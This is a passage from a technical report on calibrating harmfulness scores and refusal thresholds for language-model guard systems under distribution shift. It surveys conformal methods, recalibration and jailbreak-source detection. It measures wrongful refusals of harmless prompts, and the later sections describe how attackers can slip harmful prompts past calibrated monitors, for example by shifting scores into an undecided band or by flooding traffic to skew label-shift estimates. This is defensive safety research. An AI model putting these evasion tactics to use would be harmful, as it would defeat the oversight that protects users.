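With Llama, RISA wrongly replaced an answer with a refusal on 12 of XSTest's 100 harmless prompts, about three times the 3.9% bound. With each of the Qwen models, it did so on five. On the 200 OR-Bench prompts, the counts were ten for Llama, two for Qwen2.5 and three for Qwen3. These counts slightly understate how often harmless prompts' scores crossed the threshold, because a prompt the model had already refused could cross it without being counted.

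The 12% figure doesn't by itself refute the bound, because the bound holds on average over all the sets of 75 harmless prompts that RISA might have drawn, and any one set can give a worse threshold. If there are no ties, the true error rate for a given set follows a Beta(3, 73) distribution, which has a mean of 3.9%, but about one set in twenty gives a rate above 8%.

The bound also averages over the mix of prompts in the calibration data. If 90% of harmless traffic had an error rate of 2% and the other 10% had a rate of 21%, the average would still be 3.9%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) describes the same problem in tool calls, where an acceptable average can hide failures in a rare but dangerous field such as a payment account. It sets a separate threshold for each kind of field. RISA's calibration prompts come from two sources that its paper doesn't name, so the bound may not cover XSTest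 at all, and if XSTest is one of the sources, the bound still applies only to the average across the mix.

The sample is also small. Llama initially answered 98 of the harmless XSTest prompts, and the paper's 95% interval for the error rate on those prompts runs from 7% to 20%.

Chance alone is still an unlikely explanation. If the XSTest prompts were exchangeable with the calibration prompts, the probability that 12 or more of 100 would cross the threshold would be only about 2%, by the rank argument. That figure somewhat overstates the case because it uses the worst result of three models, but there are other signs that XSTest differs from the calibration data. The support check would reject about 1% of the prompts used to fit it, yet 4% to 9% of the harmless XSTest prompts failed it. The rules also worked badly on XSTest. They matched five of the 100 prompts, and with Llama all five matches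 turned an answer into a refusal.

A fairly small shift could explain the gap. According to *ConformalGuard* (2026), which applies conformal thresholds to phishing emails, an error bound of *α* grows to *α* + *ε* if the distribution of legitimate examples moves by a total variation distance of *ε*. (This *ε* is not RISA's error allowance.) Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A distance of 0.08 would raise RISA's bound from 3.9% to about 12%.

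Distribution shift doesn't always increase wrongful refusals. On 3,153 multiple-choice science and maths questions, RISA wrongly refused 1.5% with Qwen2.5 and under 0.2% with the other models. These questions are even less like the calibration prompts than XSTest is, but they rarely resemble harmful requests.

### Average guarantees and stronger ones

An operator has only one calibration set, so a bound on the average error rate over many possible sets may not reassure them. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2026) compares this kind of guarantee with a stricter one, which requires the error rate to stay below the target for all but a small fraction of calibration sets. The stricter guarantee needs more data or a more cautious threshold. With 75 harmless prompts, an operator who wanted 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% would have to set RISA's upper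 threshold above the highest harmless score instead of the third-highest.

Limiting false alarms doesn't limit how much unsafe content a monitor misses. Schirmer and colleagues calibrated monitors to limit false alarms, which stayed within the limit on both safety datasets. Monitors using a classifier trained for the task caught nearly all unsafe replies, but those using Llama Guard, a general-purpose guard model, caught fewer than 80% of unsafe conversations.

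Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, directly bound the rate of missed attacks, the more dangerous error, which RISA doesn't do. Their guardrail is an ordinary language model that replies "block" or "allow", so there is no score to threshold. They write 20 candidate system prompts and test each on held-out attacks. For each prompt, they calculate an upper confidence limit on the share of attacks it misses, adjusted for having tested 20. Among the prompts whose limit doesn't exceed the target, they keep the one that blocks the fewest harmless inputs. A second method uses the test results to guide further rewriting, but restricts access to the held-out attacks so that the guarantee still holds.

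Every certified prompt met its target on fresh test data. However, the first method found no prompt to certify in four of twelve settings, while the second found one in all twelve.

A strict limit on missed attacks could also block many harmless inputs. On BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in outside content, the second method's prompt for GPT-4o mini let through only 58% of harmless inputs when the target was at most 10% missed attacks, and 86% when the target was relaxed to 20%. The first method let through 84% at the 10% target, so the share of harmless inputs blocked depends heavily on which prompts the search finds.

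Jawad and colleagues state that a change in the mix of attacks can invalidate the certificate, and that the certificate doesn't cover attackers who adapt. In a separate experiment that didn't involve the certificate, the prompt that let through 58% of harmless inputs missed at most 7% of attacks when each attacker had 100 tries.

### What happens to unfamiliar prompts

If a prompt fails RISA's support check and matches no rule, the system keeps the model's first reply. RISA therefore makes no correction where it has the least evidence, and can't make the model's behaviour worse there. This is sensible for ordinary users, since refusing every unfamiliar prompt would have added refusals among the 4% to 9% of harmless XSTest prompts that failed the check.

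The drawback is that only the base model's own defences apply to an unfamiliar harmful prompt. Jailbreaks are designed to get past those defences, and they are often deliberately unfamiliar. The check hardly mattered on the harmful test prompts, since at most 3% of any set failed it, but those prompts were mostly plain requests. *RISA* reports no test with jailbreaks or with an attacker who knows how the system works.

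An attacker can stop RISA from replacing the answer without failing the support check, by moving a harmful prompt's score into the middle gap. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes a more general weakness: conformal methods usually output a set of possible labels, and an attacker can enlarge that set until it is useless while the true label stays inside it. In RISA, the middle gap corresponds to the set "harmful or harmless", which always contains the true label but never leads to action.

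### Reweighting the calibration prompts

Under covariate shift, an operator can sometimes restore the guarantee without new labels. Weighted conformal prediction, introduced by Tibshirani and colleagues, gives each calibration example a weight

*w(x) = (density of x in new traffic) / (density of x in calibration data)*

and takes the threshold from the weighted scores. Examples that have become more common count for more. With the right weights, the new score is no longer equally likely to take every rank, but its probability of taking each one is known, and the rest of the proof goes through.

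Suppose that 60 of the 75 harmless calibration prompts are in English and 15 in Portuguese, and that after a launch in Brazil, harmless traffic shifts to 20% English and 80% Portuguese. If nothing else changes, each English prompt gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each Portuguese prompt a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. A standard formula for the effective sample size, the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares, gives 75²/243.75 ≈ 23. The 75 prompts therefore carry about as much information as 23 prompts drawn from the new traffic.

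The method also reserves some weight for the new prompt, because its score might be higher than any seen so far. For a Portuguese prompt, this weight is 4/(75 + 4), or 5.1%. That exceeds the 5% error allowance, so no finite threshold is high enough. The guarantee would still hold, but only because the system would never force a refusal on a Portuguese prompt. RISA's support check has a similar effect but uses a cruder method.

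Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time. Ordinary conformal intervals contained it 90.2% of the time on unshifted data and 82.2% after a deliberate shift. Weighting raised the 82.2% to 90.8% with the true density ratios and 91.0% with estimated ones.

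To estimate the ratios, they trained classifiers to tell old inputs from new ones and used the odds as weights. This needs only unlabelled inputs, which an operator has plenty of. But the wing data had five input variables, whereas a language model's hidden state has thousands. Even with five, one classifier sometimes gave a probability of 1 that an input was new, which implies an infinite weight, so they had to cap its probabilities. A new style of jailbreak may have no counterpart in the calibration data, in which case no weighting of the old examples can represent it.

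The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a similar weighting for label shift. RISA calibrates harmful and harmless prompts separately, so both of its bounds still hold under label shift without this weighting.

### Updating the threshold as labels arrive

Weighting requires the operator to know how the traffic has changed. Adaptive conformal inference instead adjusts the threshold after each error, and its guarantee holds for any sequence of data (Gibbs and Candès, 2021, *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*).

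Applied to harmful requests, the method would work like this. The system refuses a request if its score is above the *α<sub>t</sub>* quantile of earlier harmful scores, so *α<sub>t</sub>* = 0.05 means that the threshold sits at their 5th percentile. After each harmful request, the system updates

*α<sub>t+1</sub> = α<sub>t</sub> + γ(α − err<sub>t</sub>)*,

where *α* is the target error rate, *γ* is the step size, and *err<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the system answered the request and 0 if it refused. With *α* = 0.05 and the step size Gibbs and Candès used, 0.005, each missed request lowers *α<sub>t</sub>* by 0.00475, which tightens the threshold. Each correct refusal raises it by 0.00025, which loosens the threshold a little.

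Gibbs and Candès prove that after *T* steps the observed error rate differs from the target by at most

*(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ)*.

If *α₁* = 0.05, the bound is 191/*T*. That is 19 percentage points after 1,000 harmful requests, which is practically useless with a 5% target, and 0.2 points after 100,000.

When Gibbs and Candès predicted market volatility for 12 stocks with a 90% target, the adaptive version of the method stayed close to the target throughout. A fixed version strayed far from it on some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. But the correct answer for volatility is available from market data every day, while nobody provides correct answers for refusals. Schirmer and colleagues list the lack of safety labels as an inherent difficulty of monitoring a deployed model. Reviewers could label a sample of conversations, but a jailbreak that disguises its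 purpose may fool them too. The system would then record no error and leave the threshold unchanged.

A long-run average error rate doesn't guarantee a correct decision on any particular request, even with perfect labels. Suppose the system correctly refuses 1,000 blatantly harmful requests in a row. *α<sub>t</sub>* rises from 0.05 to 0.30, so the threshold moves from the 5th percentile of harmful scores to the 30th. The system will now answer some less blatant requests that it would have refused at the start, and the average error rate can still be on target. An attacker could create such a run on purpose. The system could also average 5% by refusing every harmful request for 95 days and answering every one for five.

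*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction (2025)* describes the online guarantee as weaker than the ordinary one for this reason. A follow-up to the original method, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts (2022)*, gives bounds for shorter periods, but these are still averages over many requests.

A calibrated threshold cannot provide a practical guarantee for every individual input without further assumptions. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that any method with such a guarantee for all distributions must produce prediction intervals of infinite expected length wherever no single input has positive probability. The equivalent for refusals would be a system that almost never commits to a decision.

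### Guarantees against an attacker

Adversarially robust conformal prediction replaces the assumption that new inputs look like old ones with a limit on how far an attacker can alter them. The definition in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks (2025)* requires the usual guarantee to hold for every altered input within a distance *ε* of the original. To meet this requirement, the designer has to prove a limit on how much such an alteration can change the score.

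Suppose 95% of harmful prompts score above 0.6 before an attack, and someone proves that no permitted alteration can lower a score by more than 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 would then catch at least 95% of harmful prompts under attack. But the system would also refuse every harmless prompt scoring between 0.5 and 0.6.

Another approach is to attack the calibration examples before setting the threshold. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) shows that if the calibration attack is as strong as the real one, the calibration and test examples are exchangeable again and the guarantee holds. If the real strength is unknown, the operator can accept a tolerance, such as 87% to 93% for a 90% target, which holds across a range of attack strengths. A stronger calibration attack moves that range of strengths upwards but doesn't widen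 it, so the operator still has to guess roughly how strong attackers will be.

Both approaches suit small changes to numerical inputs but transfer poorly to prompts. A person can completely reword a harmful request without changing its meaning, or make it harmless by changing one word. No distance measure in these papers separates the two cases, and a radius large enough to include every rewording would also include many harmless prompts.

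Conformal scores can still help reveal that the calibration data are out of date. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) compare incoming attack prompts with each known attack method. For each prompt and method, they calculate the share of calibration prompts that are at least as unusual as the new one. Their detector, Persist-3, averages this evidence over ten prompts and raises an alarm if no known method explains the stream for three steps in a row.

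Across eleven attack methods and four models, Persist-3 detected 45.8% of switches to an unseen method. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known method. Detection correlated strongly (0.98) with how much the new attack differed from the closest known one, so a modest variation on an old attack is likely to go undetected.

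When Qian and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on Llama 2 and added the detectors to two existing safeguards, the share of successful attacks intercepted rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, from 30% and 40%. This result assumes that stricter review stops every prompt sent to it. The streams also contained only attack prompts, whereas a real service would first have to separate them from ordinary traffic. The detector needs a run of prompts to raise an alarm, so an attacker who succeeds on the first try finishes before it has enough evidence. *ConformalGuard* notes that monitoring in general can warn an operator that the data have shifted but doesn't restore the guarantee.

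## Does classical recalibration survive a change in the inputs?

Platt scaling and temperature scaling change the scores themselves, whereas conformal methods only choose a threshold among them. Both scaling methods are fitted to old labelled examples, so if new requests differ from those examples, a score of 0.80 may no longer mean an 80% chance of harm.

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its top category. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between that confidence and accuracy, reported here in percentage points.

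### From matched tests to shifted ones

Temperature scaling became the standard recalibration method after Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that modern networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. They compared several corrections on image and document datasets, always using calibration and test data from the same distribution. Temperature scaling was the simplest and fastest, and they found it surprisingly effective on most of the datasets.

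In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of methods for estimating model uncertainty on shifted data. They found that traditional post-hoc calibration fell short. Some methods that average over several models held up surprisingly well, but an operator can't get that benefit by rescaling a single model's scores.

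Even a small shift can cause problems. Google Research's blog post of the same name gives blurry lenses, ageing sensors and changes in popular online topics as examples. It also describes how the accuracy of models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays varied widely at hospitals outside their training data, partly because the hospitals took and processed the images in subtly different ways.

Calibration suffers more as the shift grows. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, fitted a temperature on a dataset with eight images of one category for every image of another, then tested it on increasingly different mixtures. The further the mixture moved from the original, the worse the old temperature did compared with one fitted to labels from the new mixture.

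Many later studies used only synthetic corruptions, such as standard test images with added noise or blur. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) criticises this reliance on such a limited test. Unlike a corrupted image, which looks wrong, a new kind of harmful request may look ordinary.

### New subtypes of familiar categories

Suppose an operator calibrates a guard model on fraudulent messages that imitate banks and couriers, and users then start asking for messages that imitate a cryptocurrency exchange, a new subtype of fraud. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) studied the equivalent problem for images in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*. They trained networks to recognise broad categories such as "dog" or "fungus" using only some of the subtypes in each, then tested them on the rest.

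Su and colleagues' largest dataset, IN-25, has 25 categories, with 383 subtypes in the training data and 3,872 held out. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 are smaller sets of animals and man-made objects, respectively, and iNat-25 contains species grouped by biological order. The table gives results for ResNet-50, a standard image network. Su and colleagues fitted the temperature on new images of subtypes the network had seen.

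| Dataset | Accuracy, seen / unseen | Confidence, seen / unseen | ECE on seen subtypes, before → after scaling | ECE on unseen subtypes, before → after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN-25 | 91.0 / 60.7 | 93.4 / 82.3 | 2.5 → 1.4 | 21.7 → 17.8 |
| Living-17 | 89.2 / 56.8 | 93.4 / 84.4 | 4.5 → 2.2 | 27.6 → 19.6 |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0 / 45.3 | 88.1 / 71.8 | 4.4 → 1.6 | 26.5 → 18.7 |
| iNat-25 | 76.2 / 63.6 | 86.6 / 82.9 | 10.3 → 1.4 | 19.3 → 8.3 |

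On IN-25, accuracy fell by 30 points on unseen subtypes but confidence fell by only 11, so the network was badly overconfident. Temperature scaling helped on every dataset, but far less on IN-25 than on iNat-25. An operator who checked only familiar subtypes would have found an expected calibration error of 1.4 on both datasets and could not have told which fit would hold up better.

Su and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption to familiar images and compared them with unseen subtypes that caused the same loss of accuracy. Corruption lowered confidence by 17.3 points on average, compared with 9.9 for unseen subtypes. Tests based on blur and noise may therefore understate how overconfident a model will be about new inputs that look normal.

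The right temperature could have fixed most of the average error on the unseen subtypes. When Su and colleagues fitted the temperature with labels from those subtypes, it was about 2 to 3 instead of 1.2 to 1.7, and ECE on them fell to between 2 and 5. But the same temperature raised ECE on familiar subtypes to about 10. A system would therefore need one temperature for familiar inputs, another for new ones, and a way to tell the two kinds of input apart.

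Standard novelty detectors couldn't reliably tell unseen subtypes from familiar inputs. A confidence threshold that flagged 5% of familiar inputs flagged only 12% to 16% of unseen subtypes on the three larger-gap datasets and 6% on iNat-25. A detector based on distance from the training examples in the network's hidden states did slightly worse than chance. *RISA*'s support check may have the same weakness, because it also uses distances between hidden states. It may not do as badly, though, because its language model had broad prior training. The distance detector's score rose from 0.45 to 0.75 (0.5 is chance) when Su and colleagues started from a network already trained on a wide range of images.

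The new subtypes also worsened the ranking of predictions by confidence, a problem that no choice of temperature can fix. On IN-25, the probability that a correct prediction had higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from 0.93 to 0.78.

Accuracy and calibration held up far better in some categories than in others. On unseen kinds of dog, the network had an accuracy of 96.0% and an ECE of 2.2 after training on 117 other kinds. It had trained on only three kinds of big cat, and on unseen ones its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 5.3% and its ECE rose to 80.6. The variety of subtypes in training seems to explain part of the difference. With the number of images per category held fixed, training on four subtypes instead of one reduced the calibration gap between seen and unseen subtypes from 31 points to 23.

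These figures are not direct evidence about refusals. Su and colleagues trained most of their networks from scratch, and starting from a pretrained network reduced the gap on IN-25 from 19.2 to 12.8 points. They leave open whether language models show the same overconfidence.

### How a correct score becomes wrong

A score can lose its meaning even if no individual label changes. Suppose that a guard model gives 0.90 to two types of request. Type A asks for a text message from a bank requesting a password, and 95% of these requests are harmful. Type B asks for a fake delivery notice, and 60% are harmful, because many come from companies training their staff to spot fraud. In the calibration data, type A is six times as common as type B, so the share of harmful requests at this score is

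*(6 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.60) / 7 = 0.90*.

The score is perfectly calibrated. Then the mix reverses, and type B becomes six times as common as type A:

*(1 × 0.95 + 6 × 0.60) / 7 = 0.65*.

Type A and type B requests are each as likely to be harmful as before. Only the mix has changed, which makes this covariate shift, but a request scored 0.90 now has a 65% chance of being harmful.

The calibration data can still give the right answer if the operator weights them by how much more or less common each type has become. Type A has gone from 6/7 of the requests at this score to 1/7, so its weight is (1/7) / (6/7) = 1/6. Type B has gone from 1/7 to 6/7, so its weight is 6. Suppose the calibration data contain 600 type A requests, 570 of them harmful, and 100 type B requests, 60 of them harmful. The weighted share is

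*(570 × 1/6 + 60 × 6) / (600 × 1/6 + 100 × 6) = 455 / 700 = 0.65*.

This correction reduces precision, because the 700 labels now carry only about as much information as 135 would, by the effective-sample-size formula used for the Portuguese prompts. The weights correct the average, but both types still get the same score. If the operator refuses above 0.80, the system used to refuse both types and now answers both, including type A requests, 95% of which are harmful.

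Now suppose that the calibration data contain no type B requests. The score would start at 0.95, the rate for type A, and reweighting would not change that. The weight for type B would be 6/7 divided by zero, and there would be no type B examples to apply it to. Any weight *w* on type A cancels out, since *0.95w / w* is always 0.95. The true figure is 65% if 60% of type B requests are harmful, but about 18% if only 5% are, and the operator's data would be the same in both cases.

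Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove a general form of this limit. For example, all new traffic might consist of one kind of input that is harmful 25% of the time in one scenario and 75% of the time in another. Without new labels, any procedure must give the same score in both scenarios, however much unlabelled traffic it collects, so it must be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

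### Estimating the weights

An operator rarely knows the types in advance, so the weights have to come from unlabelled requests. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, estimate them much as Tibshirani and colleagues did, with a classifier that tells old inputs from new ones. If the classifier sees equal numbers of each and *g(x)* is the probability that input *x* is old, the weight is

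*w(x) = 1/g(x) − 1*.

In the example, *g* is 6/7 for type A and 1/7 for type B, which gives the same weights of 1/6 and 6. The method then chooses the temperature that minimises the weighted error on the old labelled data. Like the weighted conformal methods in the last section, it needs the correct labels to stay the same for each input and every kind of new input to appear often enough in the old data.

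Park and colleagues express the overlap condition as a maximum weight, *U*. Their bound on the calibration error multiplies the classifier's error by a factor of *(1 + U)⁴*. With a maximum weight of 6, that factor is 2,401, so the bound loosens quickly as the old and new data differ more.

Park and colleagues also train an extra layer to represent old and new inputs as similarly as possible while still recognising the categories. The table shows ECE for three of their tests. USPS and MNIST contain handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. In the last row, the inputs change from camera photographs of office objects to product pictures from Amazon.

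| Change in data | No correction | Temperature scaling | Weighted temperature scaling | Weighting plus extra layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | 42.4 | 36.9 | 7.7 | 10.6 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 60.0 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 8.6 |
| Camera → Amazon | 35.1 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 21.3 |

Weighting worked very well between the two sets of handwritten digits. It did worse than ordinary temperature scaling between handwriting and house numbers, and its results there varied a lot from run to run. Park and colleagues attribute this variation to the small number of relevant old examples, which magnifies the effect of any error in their weights. In the last test, ordinary temperature scaling nearly doubled the calibration error and weighting did only slightly better, so leaving the scores alone would have been better than using either.

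Pampari and Ermon developed much the same method in a form that doesn't depend on the calibrator, so it works with Platt scaling as well as temperature scaling. They first tested it with the true weights. In one task, the ratio of two image categories went from 1:4 to 4:1. Platt scaling on the old data gave an ECE of 16.3, worse than the uncorrected 13.4. The weighted version reduced it to 4.0, almost as low as the 3.7 they got with labels from the new mixture.

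Changing the ratio of two categories is usually label shift. Here it is also covariate shift, because each picture has one definite label, which stays the same whatever the ratio. The wording of a request doesn't always determine its label, since the same words can come from a fraudster or a fraud trainer. If the number of fraudsters rises, those words are more likely to be harmful, and the weights no longer give the right answer.

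With estimated weights, the results depended on the calibrator. Across 12 transfers between art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs, weighting improved on unweighted Platt scaling in 11 and tied in one, but improved on unweighted temperature scaling in only six. In a controlled test, Pampari and Ermon also added random noise to the true weights, and with enough noise the weighted calibration became worse than no calibration.

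### Choosing a temperature for each input

If labels are available from several settings, an operator can try to learn how the right temperature varies between them. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, do this in three steps:

1. They fit a separate temperature to the labelled data from each setting, or "domain".
2. They fit a linear regression that predicts the temperature from the model's internal representation of an input.
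3. For each new input, they use the regression to predict a temperature and rescale that input's scores with it.

To use the method, an operator doesn't need to know which domain a new input comes from. The operator might fit a temperature of 1.2 on cookery questions and 2.0 on chemistry questions, and the method might then assign 1.6 to a question about the chemistry of baking.

Unlike a single temperature, separate temperatures for different inputs can change their ranking. Suppose a chemistry question has a raw score of 0.88 and a cookery question has 0.86. Dividing their logits by 2.0 and 1.2 changes the scores to about 0.73 and 0.82, so the cookery question now ranks higher. If the separate temperatures reflect real differences in reliability, the new order may be better. But neither score can cross 0.5, so decisions at that threshold still stay the same, as they do with a single temperature.

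The multi-domain method helped most on microscope images of cells, where each experiment counted as a domain. Yu and colleagues calibrated on four experiments and tested on 14 others. With ResNet-50, the average ECE on the new experiments was 13.8 with a single temperature and 5.3 with the multi-domain method. ECE fell by only about one point on corrupted images (5.7 to 4.6) and on photographs of landmarks (10.8 to 9.8).

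Yu and colleagues also show that pooled data can hide poor calibration. One temperature fitted to a mixture of 76 image sets gave good calibration on the mixture but much worse calibration on individual sets. An operator who reports one ECE for all traffic could similarly miss poor calibration on medical questions or in a particular language.

Their theory supports the method if the new domain resembles a mixture of the old ones. This condition was easy to meet in the corrupted-image tests, because the method was calibrated on mild and severe corruption and tested on intermediate levels. The regression would still produce a temperature for a kind of request unlike any in the calibration data, with no warning that it might be unreliable. Even in the published tests, the method did slightly worse than a single temperature on some new domains.

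### Correcting for a change in the harmful share

Label shift has a simpler repair. If only the share of harmful requests changes, Bayes' rule gives the new probability without any need to model the requests themselves. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, use a standard formula which, for two classes, is

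*s′ = s(q/p) / [s(q/p) + (1 − s)(1 − q)/(1 − p)]*,

where *s* is the old calibrated score, *p* is the old share of harmful requests and *q* is the new one.

Developers often calibrate on balanced datasets, although harmful requests may be rare in real traffic. Suppose that a request scores 0.70 after calibration on data that are 50% harmful, and that 1% of real requests are harmful. Then *q/p* = 0.02 and *(1 − q)/(1 − p)* = 1.98, so

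*s′ = (0.70 × 0.02) / (0.70 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 1.98) = 0.014 / 0.608 ≈ 0.023*.

If the share of requests that are harmful falls from 50% to 1%, a request that the guard model scored as 70% likely to be harmful is only about 2% likely to be. This doesn't mean the guard model has failed. Its score still multiplies the odds of harm by 7/3, but those odds now start at 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1.

The correction subtracts about 4.6 from every logit, so it never changes the ranking, but it can change many decisions. With the nine-to-one cost ratio from the opening example, the system should refuse when the corrected score exceeds 0.1. This is equivalent to raising the threshold on the uncorrected score from 0.10 to about 0.92. An error in *q* could therefore cause many wrong decisions.

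Alexandari and colleagues estimate *q* from unlabelled data. They start with the old share, correct every score, take the average as the new estimate and repeat until it settles. The guard model from this report's opening example shows why this can work. It gave its high score to 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. If the proportion of all requests with a high score falls from 20% to 6.5%, the new harmful share must satisfy

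*0.80q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.065*,

which gives *q* = 0.02. No one has to label a request, but the 80% and 5% must stay the same.

The old scores must also be well calibrated. Alexandari and colleagues found that temperature scaling often left the average score too high or too low for particular classes, and that adding a separate offset for each class fixed this. With two classes, temperature scaling with offsets is Platt scaling. They tested it on photographs used to detect diabetic eye disease, changing the proportion of healthy eyes from 73% to 90%. With 1,500 examples, the label-shift correction improved accuracy by 1.6 percentage points using raw scores, 2.1 using temperature scaling and 3.7 using temperature scaling with offsets.

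### A test on language-model judges

Afrin and Shihab tried all these kinds of repair on language models that grade other models' answers. These judges are more like guard models than image classifiers are, because they read text and give it a score from 0 to 1, though they score correctness instead of harm. The study covers 13 judges and 1,176 transfers between tasks such as maths, coding, summarisation and reading comprehension.

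The main results come from eight small judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The audit fitted each correction on 24 labelled answers from one task and tested it on 24 answers from another. Some methods also used another 16 answers from the new task, with or without labels. The table shows the average change in Brier score, where negative is better, and the share of transfers in which the correction made the score worse.

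| Correction | Labels used | Change in Brier score | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Old task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | Old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Weighted Platt scaling | Old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with label-shift correction | Old task | +0.023 | 49% |
| One temperature for all other tasks | Seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from new task | −0.171 | 9% |
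| Platt scaling | 16 from new task | −0.136 | 12% |

Afrin and Shihab emphasise that temperature scaling with 16 new labels made only 9% of transfers worse, compared with 34% for Platt scaling with old labels. But that comparison changes both the labels and the method. Temperature scaling with old labels made 13% worse, and the uncertainty ranges for 9% and 13% overlap almost completely. New labels helped Platt scaling much more, reducing the figure from 34% to 12%. This is probably because Platt scaling, unlike temperature scaling, fits an offset, which carries over the share of correct answers from the old task.

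The improvements also started from a very poor baseline. The average Brier score before correction was 0.414, worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by answering 0.5 every time. The best method in the table only reached about 0.243. Most of the gain therefore came from making wildly overconfident scores less extreme, and using the corrected scores was barely better than ignoring the judge.

The case for collecting new labels appears stronger when the judge is stronger. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters started at 0.299. Platt scaling with labels from another task made them slightly worse on average, at about 0.317, while 16 labels from the new task brought them down to about 0.181. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now several generations old, went from 0.232 to about 0.284 with labels from the other task and to about 0.180 with labels from the new one. The Sonnet result covers only one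 model and 56 transfers, but it suggests that a correction fitted to another task does more harm when the original scores were good.

Weighting made no difference because the tasks had almost nothing in common. The classifier that compared old and new questions usually told them apart perfectly, so no old question stood out as similar to the new ones. After Afrin and Shihab limited the extreme weights, the rest were nearly equal. This is a real-data example of the missing type B. In a simulated shift with enough overlap, the same code reduced the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as well as the true weights did.

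The label-shift correction also worked in a simulation where only the share of correct answers changed. It failed on the real transfers because a change of task also alters what correct and incorrect answers look like. An operator would face the same problem if a wave of fraud requests arrived in an unfamiliar style.

Afrin and Shihab then asked whether a small audit was enough to certify that an old correction was still safe to use. Their test relies on the fact that the average calibration error is at least as large as the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers. If a judge's scores average 0.80 on a task where 60% of the answers are correct, the calibration error is at least 0.20.

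But the certificate can only rule out a correction, because the gap can be zero even when the scores are miscalibrated. Suppose that a judge gives half the answers a score of 0.25 and the other half 0.75. If 25% of the low-scoring answers and 75% of the high-scoring ones are correct, calibration is perfect. If those rates are reversed, half the answers are still correct and the average score is still 0.50, so the gap is still zero, but every score is off by 0.50.

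The certificate also rarely rejects a correction. In audits of up to 16 labels, it rejected none in 2,688 checks. In simulations with 1,024 labels, it rejected only 12.8% of the corrections whose error exceeded 0.10. A team that can collect only a few labels would do better to use them to refit the correction.

Better probabilities also don't guarantee better decisions. In a test where the system accepted answers scoring at least 0.5 and otherwise abstained, Platt scaling fitted on other tasks reduced the share of answers accepted from 74% to 37% and raised the expected loss from 0.507 to 0.728. Recalibration could cause the same kind of sudden change in a refusal system with a fixed threshold.

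### Why an opponent is harder

These repairs suit a service whose users change gradually. If many people start asking about delivery notices, the operator can see the new requests, estimate their weights and label a sample. An attacker, unlike these users, has a reason to keep to requests that the calibration data doesn't cover, and even a few may be enough. If 10 prompts in 100,000 use a new kind of disguise, they will hardly affect the weights, the average ECE or the fitted temperature.

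A score that is perfectly calibrated on all traffic can still be wrong for an attacker's requests. Suppose that 5% of requests with a score of 0.05 are harmful, as calibration requires, and that the system refuses only requests scoring above 0.1. It will answer every request that scores 0.05. An attacker who has learned to write harmful requests with that score can send only those, so all of the attacker's requests at that score are harmful. If the attacker sends few of them, the harmful share of all requests at that score stays close to 5%.

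Attackers can also influence the unlabelled traffic that these methods learn from. In the opening example, 2,000 of 10,000 requests are harmful. The guard model gives a high score to 2,000 requests, 1,600 of them harmful, so a high score means an 80% chance of harm. If an attacker adds 20,000 harmless requests that all get a low score, high-scoring requests fall from 20% of traffic to 6.7%. The label-shift method then estimates that only 2.2% of requests are harmful and lowers the high score from 0.80 to 0.27.

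With a threshold of 0.5, the system now answers all 2,000 high-scoring requests, although 1,600 of them are still harmful. The extra traffic violates the assumption that harmless requests keep the same range of scores, and the method can't detect this because it uses no labels. Reviewing a few dozen of the high-scoring requests would reveal the mistake, if the reviewers could recognise the harmful ones.

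## How do harmfulness scores behave when prompts change?

The harmfulness scores used to decide refusals often lose their calibration on new kinds of input, as do the scores from image classifiers and answer-grading judges. A new threshold or a refitted Platt curve can repair them only if they still rank harmful requests above harmless ones.

AUROC measures only the ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The guard model in the opening example had an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.5 for chance. Many studies report only accuracy or ECE, which makes it hard to tell which kind of failure they found.

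### Nine guard models

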